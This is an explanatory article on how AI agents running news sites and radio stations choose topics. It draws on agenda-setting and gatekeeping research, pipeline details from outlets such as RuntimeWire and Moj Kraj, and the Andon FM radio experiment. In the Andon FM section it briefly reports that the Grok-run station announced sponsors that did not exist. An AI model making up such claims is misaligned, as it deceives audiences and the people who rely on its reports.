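# Agenda-setting by AI agents that choose their own topics

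## What agenda-setting, framing and gatekeeping mean

An AI agent is a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Such an agent might have web access and the job of running a news site. If nobody has given it a subject, it has to decide what to publish today.

AI agents that choose their own topics now run news sites, blogs and radio stations. An AI publisher is an outlet where AI agents choose at least some of the topics and produce the published work. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and gives it instructions. Human editors have always had to choose what to cover, and most of the vocabulary for describing that choice comes from media researchers, who have studied it since the 1940s. Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues an audience considers important. Gatekeeping is the process of choosing which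 few of the available items to publish. Framing is presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out.

In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs uses "agenda" as a purely descriptive term, with no accusation implied. An outlet's agenda is its pattern of coverage over a week, a month or a year, which results from countless small decisions by many journalists and their supervisors. At an AI publisher, a single model may make all of those decisions, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings about newspapers to AI publishers.

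### The Chapel Hill study

Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that the press supplies most of the "pictures in our heads" of a public world we never see. McCombs and Donald Shaw found a way to measure this during the 1968 US presidential election. They interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, because undecided voters seemed most likely to be influenced by the news. Each voter named the main things the government ought to deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers covered five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and the number of voters who named each one gave the public agenda. For the media agenda, the researchers measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, news magazines and network television news that reached those voters. The two agendas almost matched, with a correlation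 of +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

Five issues is not many, though. Later studies mostly compare rankings with Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between an issue's two ranks and n is the number of issues. With five issues, swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient from 1 to .90. With seven, the coefficient has to reach about .71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. McCombs counts more than 300 published studies and reports that the vast majority of their correlations are +.50 or higher. Many results of that size would be weak evidence on their own, so the case for agenda-setting rests on how often they recur and in how many countries.

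A correlation also doesn't show which agenda changed first. The papers may have taught voters what mattered, or editors who knew their readers may have covered what those readers already worried about. Both may also have followed the candidates, which McCombs and Shaw's own summary allows for when it describes the media as "reflecting what candidates are saying". Studies of presidents have found influence in both directions. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews one in which the previous month's news influenced Jimmy Carter's list of priorities in his 1978 State of the Union address, while the address had no significant effect on later coverage. The finding for Richard Nixon's 1970 address was the reverse.

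Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. The correlation between public concern and newspaper coverage of crime was +.70. The papers and the public were therefore not both just responding to more crime, although politicians campaigning on crime could still have influenced both. Experimenters later tested directly whether coverage influenced concern or the reverse, by controlling which news people saw.

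### Issues, attributes and frames

The Chapel Hill study was about first-level agenda-setting, which concerns how much coverage each issue gets and how important the audience then thinks it is. Second-level agenda-setting concerns attributes, the characteristics of an issue or person that the coverage mentions. A newspaper has room for only a few of a candidate's attributes, and those may be the ones readers then associate with the candidate. In Spain's 1996 general election, researchers compared voters' descriptions of the three main party leaders with those in the press. The median correlation was +.70 for two local newspapers and +.81 for two national ones. The results were less consistent in a study of local and provincial elections in Pamplona a year earlier, where the correlation for parliamentary candidates was +.57 with one newspaper and only +.27 with the other.

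The levels also affect each other. In the Texas research, the frequency of stories that presented crime as a threat to the ordinary person correlated with public concern at +.78, somewhat more strongly than crime coverage in general did. Texans worried about robberies of ordinary people in broad daylight and close to home, but not much about gang murders in New York.

Framing is harder to define. Most researchers start from the definition in Entman (1993), *Framing*. In this definition, a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient than the rest, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The writer does this in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. The cold war frame in American foreign news promoted all four, presenting certain civil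 wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With that wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters instead said that 400 people would die under the certain option, 22% chose it. Both versions had the same topic and the same arithmetic, so a count of topics would have shown no difference between them.

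What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Reporters covered the debate between those options in detail. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside the frame. Reporters did not treat views outside the frame as newsworthy, so those views won few supporters, which gave politicians no reason to adopt them. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced any reader.

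Scholars still dispute whether framing is distinct from second-level agenda-setting. McCombs has described framing as the selection of a small set of related attributes, which would make it a special case of the second level. Weaver and colleagues concede that this description does not always fit. For example, "guns deter crime" is a frame in the gun-control debate, but it is an argument rather than an attribute of the issue. The political communication scholar Dietram Scheufele argues that the mechanisms differ, because coverage makes an issue easier to recall, whereas a frame changes how people interpret what they read.

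For an AI publisher, it helps to distinguish first-level agenda-setting, second-level agenda-setting and framing. Picking a planned data centre as today's story is a first-level choice. Writing at length about the centre's water use and hardly at all about jobs is a second-level choice. Presenting the water use as the fault of a careless planning board, with a moratorium as the remedy, is framing.

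### The man at the gate

All of this takes the published agenda as given. Gatekeeping research examines how an outlet arrives at that agenda, and it began with a study of the stories one editor rejected. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin had observed that news travels through channels with gates, which are often controlled by a person. For *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), David Manning White persuaded the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, with a circulation of about 30,000, to keep every news-agency dispatch he turned down during one week in February 1949. After closing his pages each night, the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it.

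Mr. Gates received about 12,400 column inches from three agencies and used 1,297, rejecting roughly nine-tenths of the copy. White sorted the reasons into two groups. In 423 cases the editor thought the event not worth reporting, with notes such as "not interesting", "dull writing", "B.S." (18 times), "propaganda" (16 times) and "He's too Red" (once). Another 910 notes concerned the choice among competing or still-developing reports, and 640 of those were about space or lateness. The later in the evening a story arrived, the more likely the page was already full. When asked about his prejudices, Mr. Gates admitted disliking President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome".

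White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective", but about half of the editor's reasons were about space or lateness, which hardly supports that conclusion. Reese and Ballinger (2001) make the same criticism in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*. They add that few of the editor's notes were blatantly personal, though later writers quoted those constantly, and that White overstated the editor's power, since the agency stories he chose from were much alike. They also argue that looking at whether a story gets in misses how it is framed.

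Another weakness of the notes as evidence is that Mr. Gates gave different reasons for rejecting the same statement. Cardinal Stritch of Chicago had criticised the agencies' coverage of a trial in Hungary, and his statement reached Mr. Gates three times in one evening, once from each agency. He rejected it first as "propaganda itself", then as "No space-pure propaganda", and finally with only the note "Would pass". He also told White, "I go for human interest stories in a big way," yet human interest made up 35.0% of the copy he received and 23.2% of what he used. That comparison is a bit unfair to him, because all three agencies were filing on the same big trial and their duplicate stories inflated the first figure. Still, his case is a reason for caution about learning an agent's preferences by asking it.

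McCombs and Shaw noticed that the mix of topics Mr. Gates chose resembled the mix the news agencies sent him. The rank correlation was .64, and it was .80 when another researcher repeated the study with the same man 17 years later. Either he was copying the agencies' proportions or he and the agencies shared a sense of what news is. Three decades after the original study, *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) tried to separate the two explanations. Whitney and Becker gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two decks of 98 news items and had them choose 21 from each. One deck followed the usual agency proportions, and the other held 14 items in every category. A panel had rated the items so that, within each category, the two decks were about equally newsworthy.

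The table gives each category's share of the deck and of the editors' choices, in per cent, and the selection ratio, which is the second figure divided by the first. For any outlet, the selection ratio is a topic's share of what the outlet publishes divided by the topic's share of the candidate pool (everything the outlet could have published).

| Category | Usual deck: supplied | Chosen | Ratio | Even deck: supplied | Chosen | Ratio |
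|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.04 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 0.77 |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1 | 7.3 | 1.03 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 1.45 |
| Crime and vice | 11.2 | 14.5 | 1.29 | 14.3 | 16.0 | 1.12 |
| Human interest | 14.3 | 17.9 | 1.25 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.82 |
| National | 16.3 | 19.8 | 1.21 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 1.55 |
| Political | 21.4 | 21.7 | 1.01 | 14.3 | 9.7 | 0.68 |
| International | 24.5 | 13.4 | 0.55 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 0.61 |

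The editors' choices from the two decks were practically unrelated (a correlation of −.05). If they had had a fixed sense of the right mix, they would have rebuilt it from the even deck. When the supply of labour news nearly tripled, the editors' use of it doubled. Whitney and Becker conclude that newsrooms largely accept the proportions the agencies send them, so a few agency editors set much of the local agenda.

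That seems right, with two qualifications. Human interest had the same share of both decks, yet the editors treated it differently, so supply does not explain everything. By contrast, the editors chose international news at a little over half its share of either deck, which looks like a real and stable reluctance. A raw count of stories would have hidden this, because international news was so plentiful in the usual deck that it still filled 13.4% of the places.

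### From ranking to writing

Researchers extended these ideas to software once search engines and recommender systems (the programs that fill social media feeds and news apps) began to determine which stories people saw. In #ISOJ's *AI and the News* (2022), Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos describe searching Google every hour for "Joe Biden" and "Donald Trump" during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. They compared the topics of the top ten results with those of 27,073 news articles on the candidates. The order of topics was similar, with rank correlations of about .71 for both men, but the proportions differed. Elections made up 26.6% of the topics in the results for Trump and 3.3% in those for Biden. Users could influence the topics by adding search terms, but the effect varied. Adding immigration to a search for Biden raised that topic's share from zero to 5.8%,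 while adding the environment raised its share only from 8.1% to 9.9%. In *Robo-Reporters* (2026), Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee summarise earlier findings that recommender systems favour content that draws engagement and under-represent some perspectives.

A search engine or recommender ranks what other people have made. It can make a story more or less prominent, but the story's writer chooses its attributes and frame, and if nobody has written about a subject, there is nothing to rank. An agent that both selects and writes doesn't have these limits. White described news as passing through a chain of people, from reporter to rewrite man to bureau chief to wire editor, each of whom acts as a gatekeeper. An agent can take over most of that chain, though it still depends on somebody having reported the facts. It also gathers much of its own candidate pool. The agencies delivered Mr. Gates's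 copy to his desk, but an agent with a search tool types a query, which rules out most of the day's events before the agent sees any results. If supply shapes selection as strongly as it did in Ohio, the first few searches may matter more than the final pick.

There is little direct evidence on agents that choose their own topics. Kraishan and colleagues ran four agent designs, all built on the same Claude model, through 50 journalism tasks each. In the one design whose filtering they could follow stage by stage, the agent discarded 71.7% of its sources. They compare this with human gatekeeping. The resemblance to the nine-tenths that Mr. Gates rejected is suggestive but loose, because one figure counts sources and the other column inches. The researchers also set every task, so the agents chose which sources to rely on but not what to write about.

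### A scale of editorial freedom

That experiment and the agent with no assigned subject are at opposite extremes in how much of the choice of topic the operator leaves open.

1. Topic assigned. The operator names the subject and the agent covers it, as in the experiment by Kraishan and colleagues. The first-level choice belongs to the operator. The agent still selects sources and attributes, and it can still frame.

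2. Topic picked from a list. This was the position of Mr. Gates and of the Ohio editors. An observer who has the list knows the candidate pool exactly and can work out selection ratios, but whoever drew up the list has done a good part of the agenda-setting. The roles can also be reversed: another study in the #ISOJ issue describes AI4Reporters, a prototype that combs the records of state legislatures for possible stories and leaves a human reporter to choose among them.

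3. Topic picked within a beat. The operator fixes a field, say a state legislature or the local courts, and the agent finds its own stories there. The pool now has a boundary but no inventory, so an observer has to reconstruct what the agent passed over.

4. Topic wholly free. The operator fixes no subject at all. In principle the pool is everything that happened, and nobody can calculate a share of it without first deciding what counts as available. The agent still chooses with some text in front of it: its instructions, the results of its searches, whatever it published yesterday. This text is its context, and an operator who has assigned no subject may still have written a good deal of it.

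## How an AI publisher arrives at a topic

There are still few AI publishers. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports that about 30 outlets worldwide have built their whole workflow around AI. The figure comes from Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. Some of these outlets have a human editor review every story, while others leave nearly everything to the agents.

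The count depends on what one treats as an outlet. Daily News is a platform where people run a paper for their town and fill it with AI-written articles. Ancestry.com co-founder Paul Allen launched it in October 2026, and by early December it had 45 papers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*. Thirty-four had a human editor, who could make as many or as few of the decisions as they liked, and 11 had none. If each paper counted as an outlet, this one company would have more outlets than Gorchinskaya's whole list. But the same software supplies all 45 papers, so it makes more sense to count systems when studying how agents choose topics.

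### One item's path

RuntimeWire, an American site that Ryan Merket runs alone, covers startups, funding and AI. In *How I Built RuntimeWire* (2026), Merket describes the site's software as it stood in May 2026, in enough detail to trace what it would do if the founder of a small company announced on X that the company had raised money, then explained its plans in a dozen more posts.

Every 30 seconds a program checks which sources are due for a visit. The sources are RSS feeds (lists of new articles that websites publish for software to read), ordinary web pages, lists of accounts on X, and Threads. If the founder's account is on one of the lists, the program collects the whole thread, up to about 50 posts, and stores it in a table of candidates. It also guesses a category, such as funding or products, by matching words, before any language model has read the item. If the founder is on none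 of the lists and no listed source mentions the announcement, it doesn't enter the table, even though nobody has rejected it.

A language model then acts as assignment editor. On each run, the software drops candidates older than about 48 hours and passes up to 25 of the rest to the model, which sorts them, removes duplicates and scores how newsworthy each one is. Merket used GPT-5 mini, a small, fast model, and tuned its instructions more than those of any other agent.

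If the announcement gets through, a reporter agent writes the article and a copy-desk agent edits it. The system adds tags and links to the companies and people mentioned, then publishes the article at once or puts it in a queue. Merket told Kahn that the system holds a story if the evidence is thin, or if it cannot verify the account or attribute a central fact. Once the article is published, RuntimeWire's own agents and those of other outlets can find it.

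Most AI publishers seem to have some version of these stages (gathering, shortlisting, a decision to write, checks, publication, and the return of the published text), but the order and division of labour vary. Some write first and select afterwards. In the build log *Two AI agents run my news site*, an expensive model, Claude Fable 5, writes the editorial rulebook and reviews the output, while a cheaper one, MiniMax-M3, scans the feeds and drafts articles three times a day. At both this site and RuntimeWire, a cheap model goes through the raw feeds, the stage at which an outlet passes over most potential stories. It can therefore be misleading to attribute an outlet's choice of topics to a single model, since the model that wrote an article may have had no part in choosing its subject, and a third model may have written the rules for the choice.

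### The chance of publication

An item has to pass every stage to appear, so its chance of publication is a product with one factor for each stage:

P(published) = P(gathered) × P(shortlisted | gathered) × P(written | shortlisted) × P(passes checks | written) × P(published | passes checks)

The vertical bar means "given that". The equation holds for any system in which an item must pass each stage to reach the next, whether or not the stages are independent.

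With invented figures of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.75 and 1, the product is 0.06, or six items in a hundred. Suppose the system is biased against stories about trade unions, so that one of those factors is half as large for them. Their chance falls to three in a hundred, whichever factor it is. A reader of the site sees too few union stories but cannot tell whether the searches missed them, the assignment editor marked them down or the fact-checker blocked them.

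Small preferences also compound. If each of the five stages favours a topic by 20%, the topic ends up about 2.5 times as likely to appear (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), although someone inspecting any single stage would find little wrong. Opposing preferences can cancel out, so a site can look neutral when its searches turn up twice as many stories on a topic and a checker then blocks half of them.

By Bayes' rule, the selection ratio used earlier for the Ohio editors equals the chance of publication for an item on the topic divided by the chance for an average item in the pool. It is therefore the product of one ratio for each stage. If court stories are 0.9 times as likely as the average candidate to make the shortlist and, once written, half as likely as the average draft to pass the checks, with no difference elsewhere, their overall ratio is 0.45, and the checks account for most of the reduction. An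 outlet that logged every stage could do this calculation for each of its topics.

The answer, however, depends on which items count as the pool. Most logs would start with the items the system gathered, so the calculation would omit the first factor, and a topic that the searches never return would have no selection ratio.

At the gathering stage, the factors for a topic often depend on the operator's list of sources. Rusconi reports in *AI agents and cryptographic hashes* that 12 agents on the Italian platform ProofPress monitor some 4,000 sources and pick out what is relevant, while humans decide the editorial line, tone and reference sources. The 11 Daily News papers with no editor draw on Citizen Portal, another of Allen's ventures, which collects government documents and transcripts of public meetings. A problem that never comes before the council has little chance of reaching those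 papers, however much it bothers residents. The San Jose paper, which has an editor, recently had the weather, a pet adoption and a local soccer player on its front page.

Instructions about style may influence an agent's decision to write. The Dissent, a San Francisco site, gives its agents personalities, including a city hall reporter described as "skeptical without being snide". Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, thinks these personalities make it easier to see whether one agent behaves differently from the rest. The reporter's description might also make it prefer stories that give it something to be sceptical about, though nobody has shown that it does.

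Fact-checking can favour some topics over others. A lawsuit comes with a filing that an agent can read and quote. Tenants who say their landlord ignores them may have no document, so RuntimeWire's rule against unverifiable accounts would stop their story more often than one about a lawsuit, even if it were true and important. The rule is sensible for a newsroom that cannot report in person, but over a year it would tilt coverage towards institutions that publish documents.

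The equation simplifies by treating each item's chance of publication as independent of the other items, when in practice items compete. RuntimeWire's assignment editor reads up to 25 candidates together, and a modest funding round may score better beside 24 press releases than beside a big acquisition. The factors are therefore best read as averages over many days.

### Who decides at three outlets

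RuntimeWire, Redazione Zero in Italy and Moj Kraj in Croatia all let software do most of the selecting, but each leaves a different part of it to a person. The details about Moj Kraj come from *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Kahn's reporting that was drafted with AI and then edited by Abu-Fadel.

| | Redazione Zero | RuntimeWire | Moj Kraj |
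|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General news | Startups, funding and AI | More than 124 localities |
| Person in charge | Emilio Salmeri, publisher | Ryan Merket, founder and editor-in-chief | Tihomir Jauk, developer |
| Gathering | Two agents, on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Software that polls listed sources; sometimes Merket | Over 2,000 sources |
| Choosing what to write | The system, under a public charter | A small model under Merket's instructions; sometimes Merket | The system, which produces about 100 drafts a day |
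| Checking | AI verifiers that can block a story | Automatic holds; Merket for some stories | A score, with a threshold for publication |

Salmeri has gone furthest in giving up the daily choice of stories, and doesn't select, review or approve anything before publication. Every morning two agents independently gather news, and automated checks filter what they find. The system selects and writes the stories, separate AI verifiers check the facts, and a last agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

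The effect of a second gatherer depends on how the outlet combines the two lists. If each agent has a 0.5 chance of finding a given story, the story's chance of making the combined list is 0.75 when the outlet keeps everything either agent found, and 0.25 when it keeps only what both found. Both figures assume that the agents find stories independently. If they always miss the same stories, the chance stays at 0.5 under either rule, and adding the second company's model makes no difference.

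Salmeri's strongest influence on the agenda is the public charter. It bans crime and court reporting, limits health coverage (no medical advice, no dosages) and requires that minors never be identifiable. In the equation, the ban sets one factor to zero for every crime story, which makes the whole product zero. The absence of crime stories on Redazione Zero is therefore no evidence about the Anthropic and OpenAI models, which might have chosen many of them without the ban.

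Salmeri bases the rules on responsibility rather than news judgement. He told Kahn that the hardest ones sit "exactly where my responsibility is greatest". A mistake about a named defendant can ruin someone and bring a lawsuit, so the ban is easy to defend. It is also a large first-level agenda-setting decision, because a reader who got all their news from Redazione Zero would see none of the kind of crime coverage that was associated with public concern in Texas.

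Accounts of who decides what RuntimeWire publishes differ somewhat. In an email to Ingram about the site's first 11 weeks, Merket wrote that it had launched with "a human editor making the final call". Ingram writes that the site publishes many articles automatically or with minimal oversight. Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* reports nearly 2,000 articles since the launch, many of them with no human intervention. These accounts are consistent if "the final call" means control over the rules. Merket told Kahn that his editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, with choosing the system's priorities and "deciding what can be published automatically".

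Merket also picks stories himself. For the site's best-known scoop, about rogue OpenAI agents, he spotted the disclosure in a conference transcript, judged it newsworthy and fed it to his agents. The first three factors in the equation were therefore 1, and only the checks remained. Because a tally of RuntimeWire's topics combines his choices with the model's, an outsider would need to know which stories he supplied before drawing conclusions about the model.

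The site's output may depend on Merket's attention, but the evidence is weak. He told *Wired* that the site published more than 80 articles in a week when he was camping and ran it from his phone. It averaged about 148 a week over its first 11 weeks. A slow news week, or a week early in the site's run, could explain the gap equally well.

Moj Kraj applies its main filter after drafts are written. Of roughly 100 drafts a day, only 20 to 30 score high enough to publish. The score covers several factors, including neutrality. The neutrality factor is presumably meant to judge how a draft treats its subject, but it may also favor some subjects over others. A notice about roadworks is almost always neutral, while a fair report of a bitter planning dispute has to quote angry people, and a scoring model may mark it down for their anger.

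If each Moj Kraj story concerns one locality, 30 stories a day leave at least 94 of the 124 localities without coverage on any given day. Which places it covers over a month, and how often, is as much a part of its agenda as the split between politics and sport.

If a system writes drafts before scoring them and its operator keeps the rejects, researchers can see what the system wrote but didn't publish, much as the dispatches that Mr. Gates saved for White showed what he had turned down. A system that rejects candidates before writing leaves only other people's headlines and posts to study.

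Some AI-native newsrooms instead have a person review drafts at the end of the process. Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief and only human hire of Montreal's *Journal Métro*, verifies every AI-generated draft. In Arizona, the *Tucson Daily Brief* publishes routine summaries of RSS items automatically, but founder Nicholas De Leon edits and fact-checks each report on a town hall meeting. This review lets editors control errors but gives them less control over topics, because an editor who sees only finished drafts can reject a subject but cannot notice that one is missing. The Ohio wire editors were in a similar position when the mix of topics the news agencies sent them shaped the mix they selected.

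### What RuntimeWire's 2.3% counts

The most precise published figure for an AI publisher's selectivity comes from Merket's email to Ingram, which says that RuntimeWire published 1,627 articles in 11 weeks, or 2.3% of 71,796 stories. It is not entirely clear what those 71,796 stories were.

Ingram describes the 71,796 stories as "written in that period", but they are much more likely to be items the program collected than articles it wrote. In the process Merket described in May, the system writes up stories only after it has approved them. Merket also uses "stories" for the raw items that the program collects, and the table that holds them is called "ingested_stories". If the agents had written all 71,796, they would have produced about 930 articles a day and thrown away all but 21 of them. Merket says the site costs about $100 a day to run, so each article would have cost about 11 cents,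 which isn't impossible. No published breakdown settles which reading is correct.

On that reading, 2.3% is the product of every factor in the equation except the first, so it doesn't measure what the sources left out. It is also a share of items, not events. Twenty feeds may carry the same product launch, and an assignment editor that removes duplicates would reject 19 of those items even if it judged the launch worth covering. RuntimeWire's coverage of distinct events must therefore be higher than 2.3%, perhaps much higher.

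These figures can't be used to rank the three by strictness because they are measured differently. Moj Kraj's 20 to 30%, which looks ten times more generous, is a share of the drafts that the system had already decided to write, while Mr. Gates's one-tenth is measured in column inches.

At 930 items a day and at most 25 per run, the assignment editor would have to run about once every 39 minutes to look at each item once. If it ran less often, some items would pass the 48-hour limit and count as rejected without any model having read them. Similarly, Mr. Gates's most common notes on the stories he rejected were about space and lateness.

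### One model in four designs

An outlet's choices depend on its model and instructions, and may also depend on how the operator divides the work among agents. Kraishan and colleagues designed their *Robo-Reporters* experiment to isolate this last factor. All four of their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had the same tools for searching and reading the web. In January 2026, each agent did the same 50 tasks once, for a total of 200 runs. The tasks ranged from checking a single claim to summarising events, building timelines and investigating hidden conflicts of interest.

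In the single-process design, one model planned and carried out the whole task. The chain design, built on the LangChain framework, followed five fixed steps. The team design (CrewAI) split the work among a researcher, a writer and an editor. The loop design (AutoGPT) kept revising until the agent judged its own work satisfactory. The last column of the table gives the number of different websites divided by the approximate number of citations over all 50 tasks.

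| Design | Sources cited per task | Different websites cited | Wikipedia's share of citations | Websites per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single process | 4.2 | 139 | 10.4% | 0.66 |
| Chain | 3.0 | 104 | 16.1% | 0.69 |
| Team | 2.5 | 94 | 20.2% | 0.75 |
| Loop | 3.5 | 117 | 20.3% | 0.67 |

The single-process agent used the widest range of websites, and Kraishan and colleagues call its sources the most diverse. But it also cited the most sources, which usually means more websites, and the team design was the most varied per citation. The designs differed more clearly in how many sources they cited. The same model cited 4.2 sources per task when it worked alone and 2.5 when an editor agent reviewed the result. The kinds of website (news, reference, government, academic) didn't differ significantly between designs.

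The single-process agent was also the only one whose filtering the researchers could follow. On average, it consulted 15.0 sources per task, extracted the full text of 6.8 and cited 4.2. In the equation, the factor for getting from the search results to a full reading is therefore 0.453, and the factor for getting from a full reading to a citation is 0.618. Their product, 0.28, is the share of sources cited, which matches the 71.7% rejected apart from rounding. The agent dropped more than half of the sources before extracting their full text, when it could have seen little more than a title and a snippet. If agents filter possible topics in the same way, a story's headline could affect its chances of being chosen more than its contents do.

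The agent cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. It also cited 55% of recent sources and 38% of older ones, but these two figures can't both be shares of everything it consulted, because both exceed the overall rate of 28%. They may leave out undated pages. The direction of these differences is plausible, though their size is uncertain. They matter for any AI publisher because an agent that trusts established institutions more than blogs will tend to find the institutions' subjects easier to write about.

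The experiment did not test how agents choose topics, because the researchers assigned every task. A model that drops 72% of its sources when told to check a claim may behave quite differently when asked what is worth covering today. Each task was also run only once, so the results do not show how much the same agent would vary between runs. The other three designs ran their searches inside ready-made software that recorded only the final citations, so Kraishan and colleagues could not calculate the rejection rates needed to test their prediction that designs with several stages would be more selective. An operator who builds a newsroom on such software without adding logs will not be able to tell what the agents passed over either.

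### When past output comes back

What an agent published yesterday can influence which topic it chooses today, because some of that material returns to its context.

An AI publisher's past coverage affects its next topic most directly through a memory that the operator builds on purpose. CoClaw describes a news pipeline on the agent software OpenClaw that keeps memory files between runs and logs its decisions, so that a new run doesn't "begin from amnesia". Without memory, an agent might cover the same funding round every morning. But memory may also encourage repetition, because language models learn to continue the text they are given, and a context full of housing stories may make them more likely to write another.

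An agent that searches the open web for today's news could also find its own story, rewritten by another outlet, and treat it as new evidence that the subject matters. By the summer, Techmeme, which collects technology news, had mentioned RuntimeWire more than 35 times. Citybiz, an apparently AI-powered business site, published its own version of RuntimeWire's OpenAI scoop. Ingram uses this example to illustrate the risk of AI systems rewriting each other's stories.

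Reader behavior can also influence which topics an AI publisher covers. NewsSerif, a company that sells an agent-run newsroom, advertises that it tracks what the audience reads and tunes its agents "to source more of what performs" while keeping a balanced mix. This is sales material, not test evidence, but if the description is accurate, the feedback affects how agents gather stories, the stage where it would be hardest to see from outside. Daily News could create a similar feedback loop. Its software scores each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning after publication, and the company could use those scores to influence later articles.

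A simple formula shows how much such feedback could matter:

P(k) = (a·p_k + n_k) / (a + n)

Here P(k) is the probability that the agent's next item is on topic k, and p_k is its initial preference, which is the same probability when the context has no past items. The context holds n past items, of which n_k are on topic k. The weight a sets how strongly the initial preference influences the next choice. It works like a number of imaginary past items, divided among the topics in proportion to the initial preferences.

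In this example, an agent would initially give housing one story in five (p_k = 0.2), and the weight on that initial share is a = 10. By chance, or because of a busy week for housing, 5 of its last 10 items were about housing. The probability that its next story is about housing is then P(k) = (10 × 0.2 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.35, up from 0.20. It would be only 0.23 with a = 90, but 0.47 with a = 1, because the agent would then mostly copy its recent output.

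If the agent starts with an empty record and afterwards sees everything it has published, the same formula describes a process called a Pólya urn. Averaged over many identical agents, housing keeps its 20% share indefinitely, so the feedback doesn't favour any topic overall. But each agent settles at its own share, and with a = 10 those shares have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Two copies of one agent, with the same model, instructions and news, could quite easily end up giving housing 8% and 32% of their output because of chance differences in their early choices. The chance that housing fills at least half of an agent's first ten items is about 9% with feedback, compared with about 3% without it.

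When an agent sees only its ten latest items, its housing share still moves above and below 20%, but past chance swings drop out of the context and the share never settles far from where it began. The amount of its archive an agent reads could therefore determine whether a temporary focus on one topic becomes permanent. An operator might choose that amount based on cost.

The formula is illustrative and is not fitted to data from any outlet. It keeps p_k fixed, although a real agent's preference would change with the news. It also allows feedback in only one direction, whereas an instruction to avoid repetition would make a topic less likely after the agent had covered it. A system that removes duplicates, as RuntimeWire's does, may have both effects, making a second story on the same funding round less likely and further stories about funding more likely. To estimate the parameter a for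 a real outlet, someone would have to give the same agent the same news several times, with its memory full, empty and filled with somebody else's stories, and compare what it picked.

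## Four AI radio stations and what each chose to cover

Andon FM, a set of four internet radio stations, is the closest thing so far to giving different models the same news and watching what they do with it. It is run by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses and reports what happens. The company had already put agents in charge of a shop, a café and several vending machines when it gave one station each to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) covers roughly their first half-year on air.

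Each agent got $20 to buy songs and the same opening instruction: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." The instruction added that, as far as the agent knew, it would broadcast forever. It specified no topics, so the agents had wide editorial freedom. They bought and scheduled the music, wrote the talk between songs, posted on X and managed the money. They could also search the web for news or anything else to discuss on air.

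In the first months, the stations ran a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X. Andon Labs later moved all four to the software that runs its shop and café, partly because they were doing so badly as businesses. Only the Gemini station had sold a sponsorship, for $45, while the Grok station announced sponsors that didn't exist.

Co-founder Lukas Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson in *We let AIs run radio stations* on the forum Hacker News, described the project as a test of whether AIs can run companies. O'Brien (2026), in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*, calls it a stunt and compares the lab's work to a satirical art project. Nobody designed it as a study of news judgement, but all four stations were on air during the same big news event, so their coverage can be compared.

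### Which model was on air when

Andon Labs replaced models during the run. The dates for the Gemini station come from Andon Labs' own report, and those for the later Claude and Grok models come from The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

| Station | Model | On air |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | January to at least 4 March 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | From April |
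| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 to 17 December 2025 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December to 28 April |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | From 30 April |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Earlier Grok | Until May |
| | Grok 4.3 | From May |
| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | At the time of the May report |

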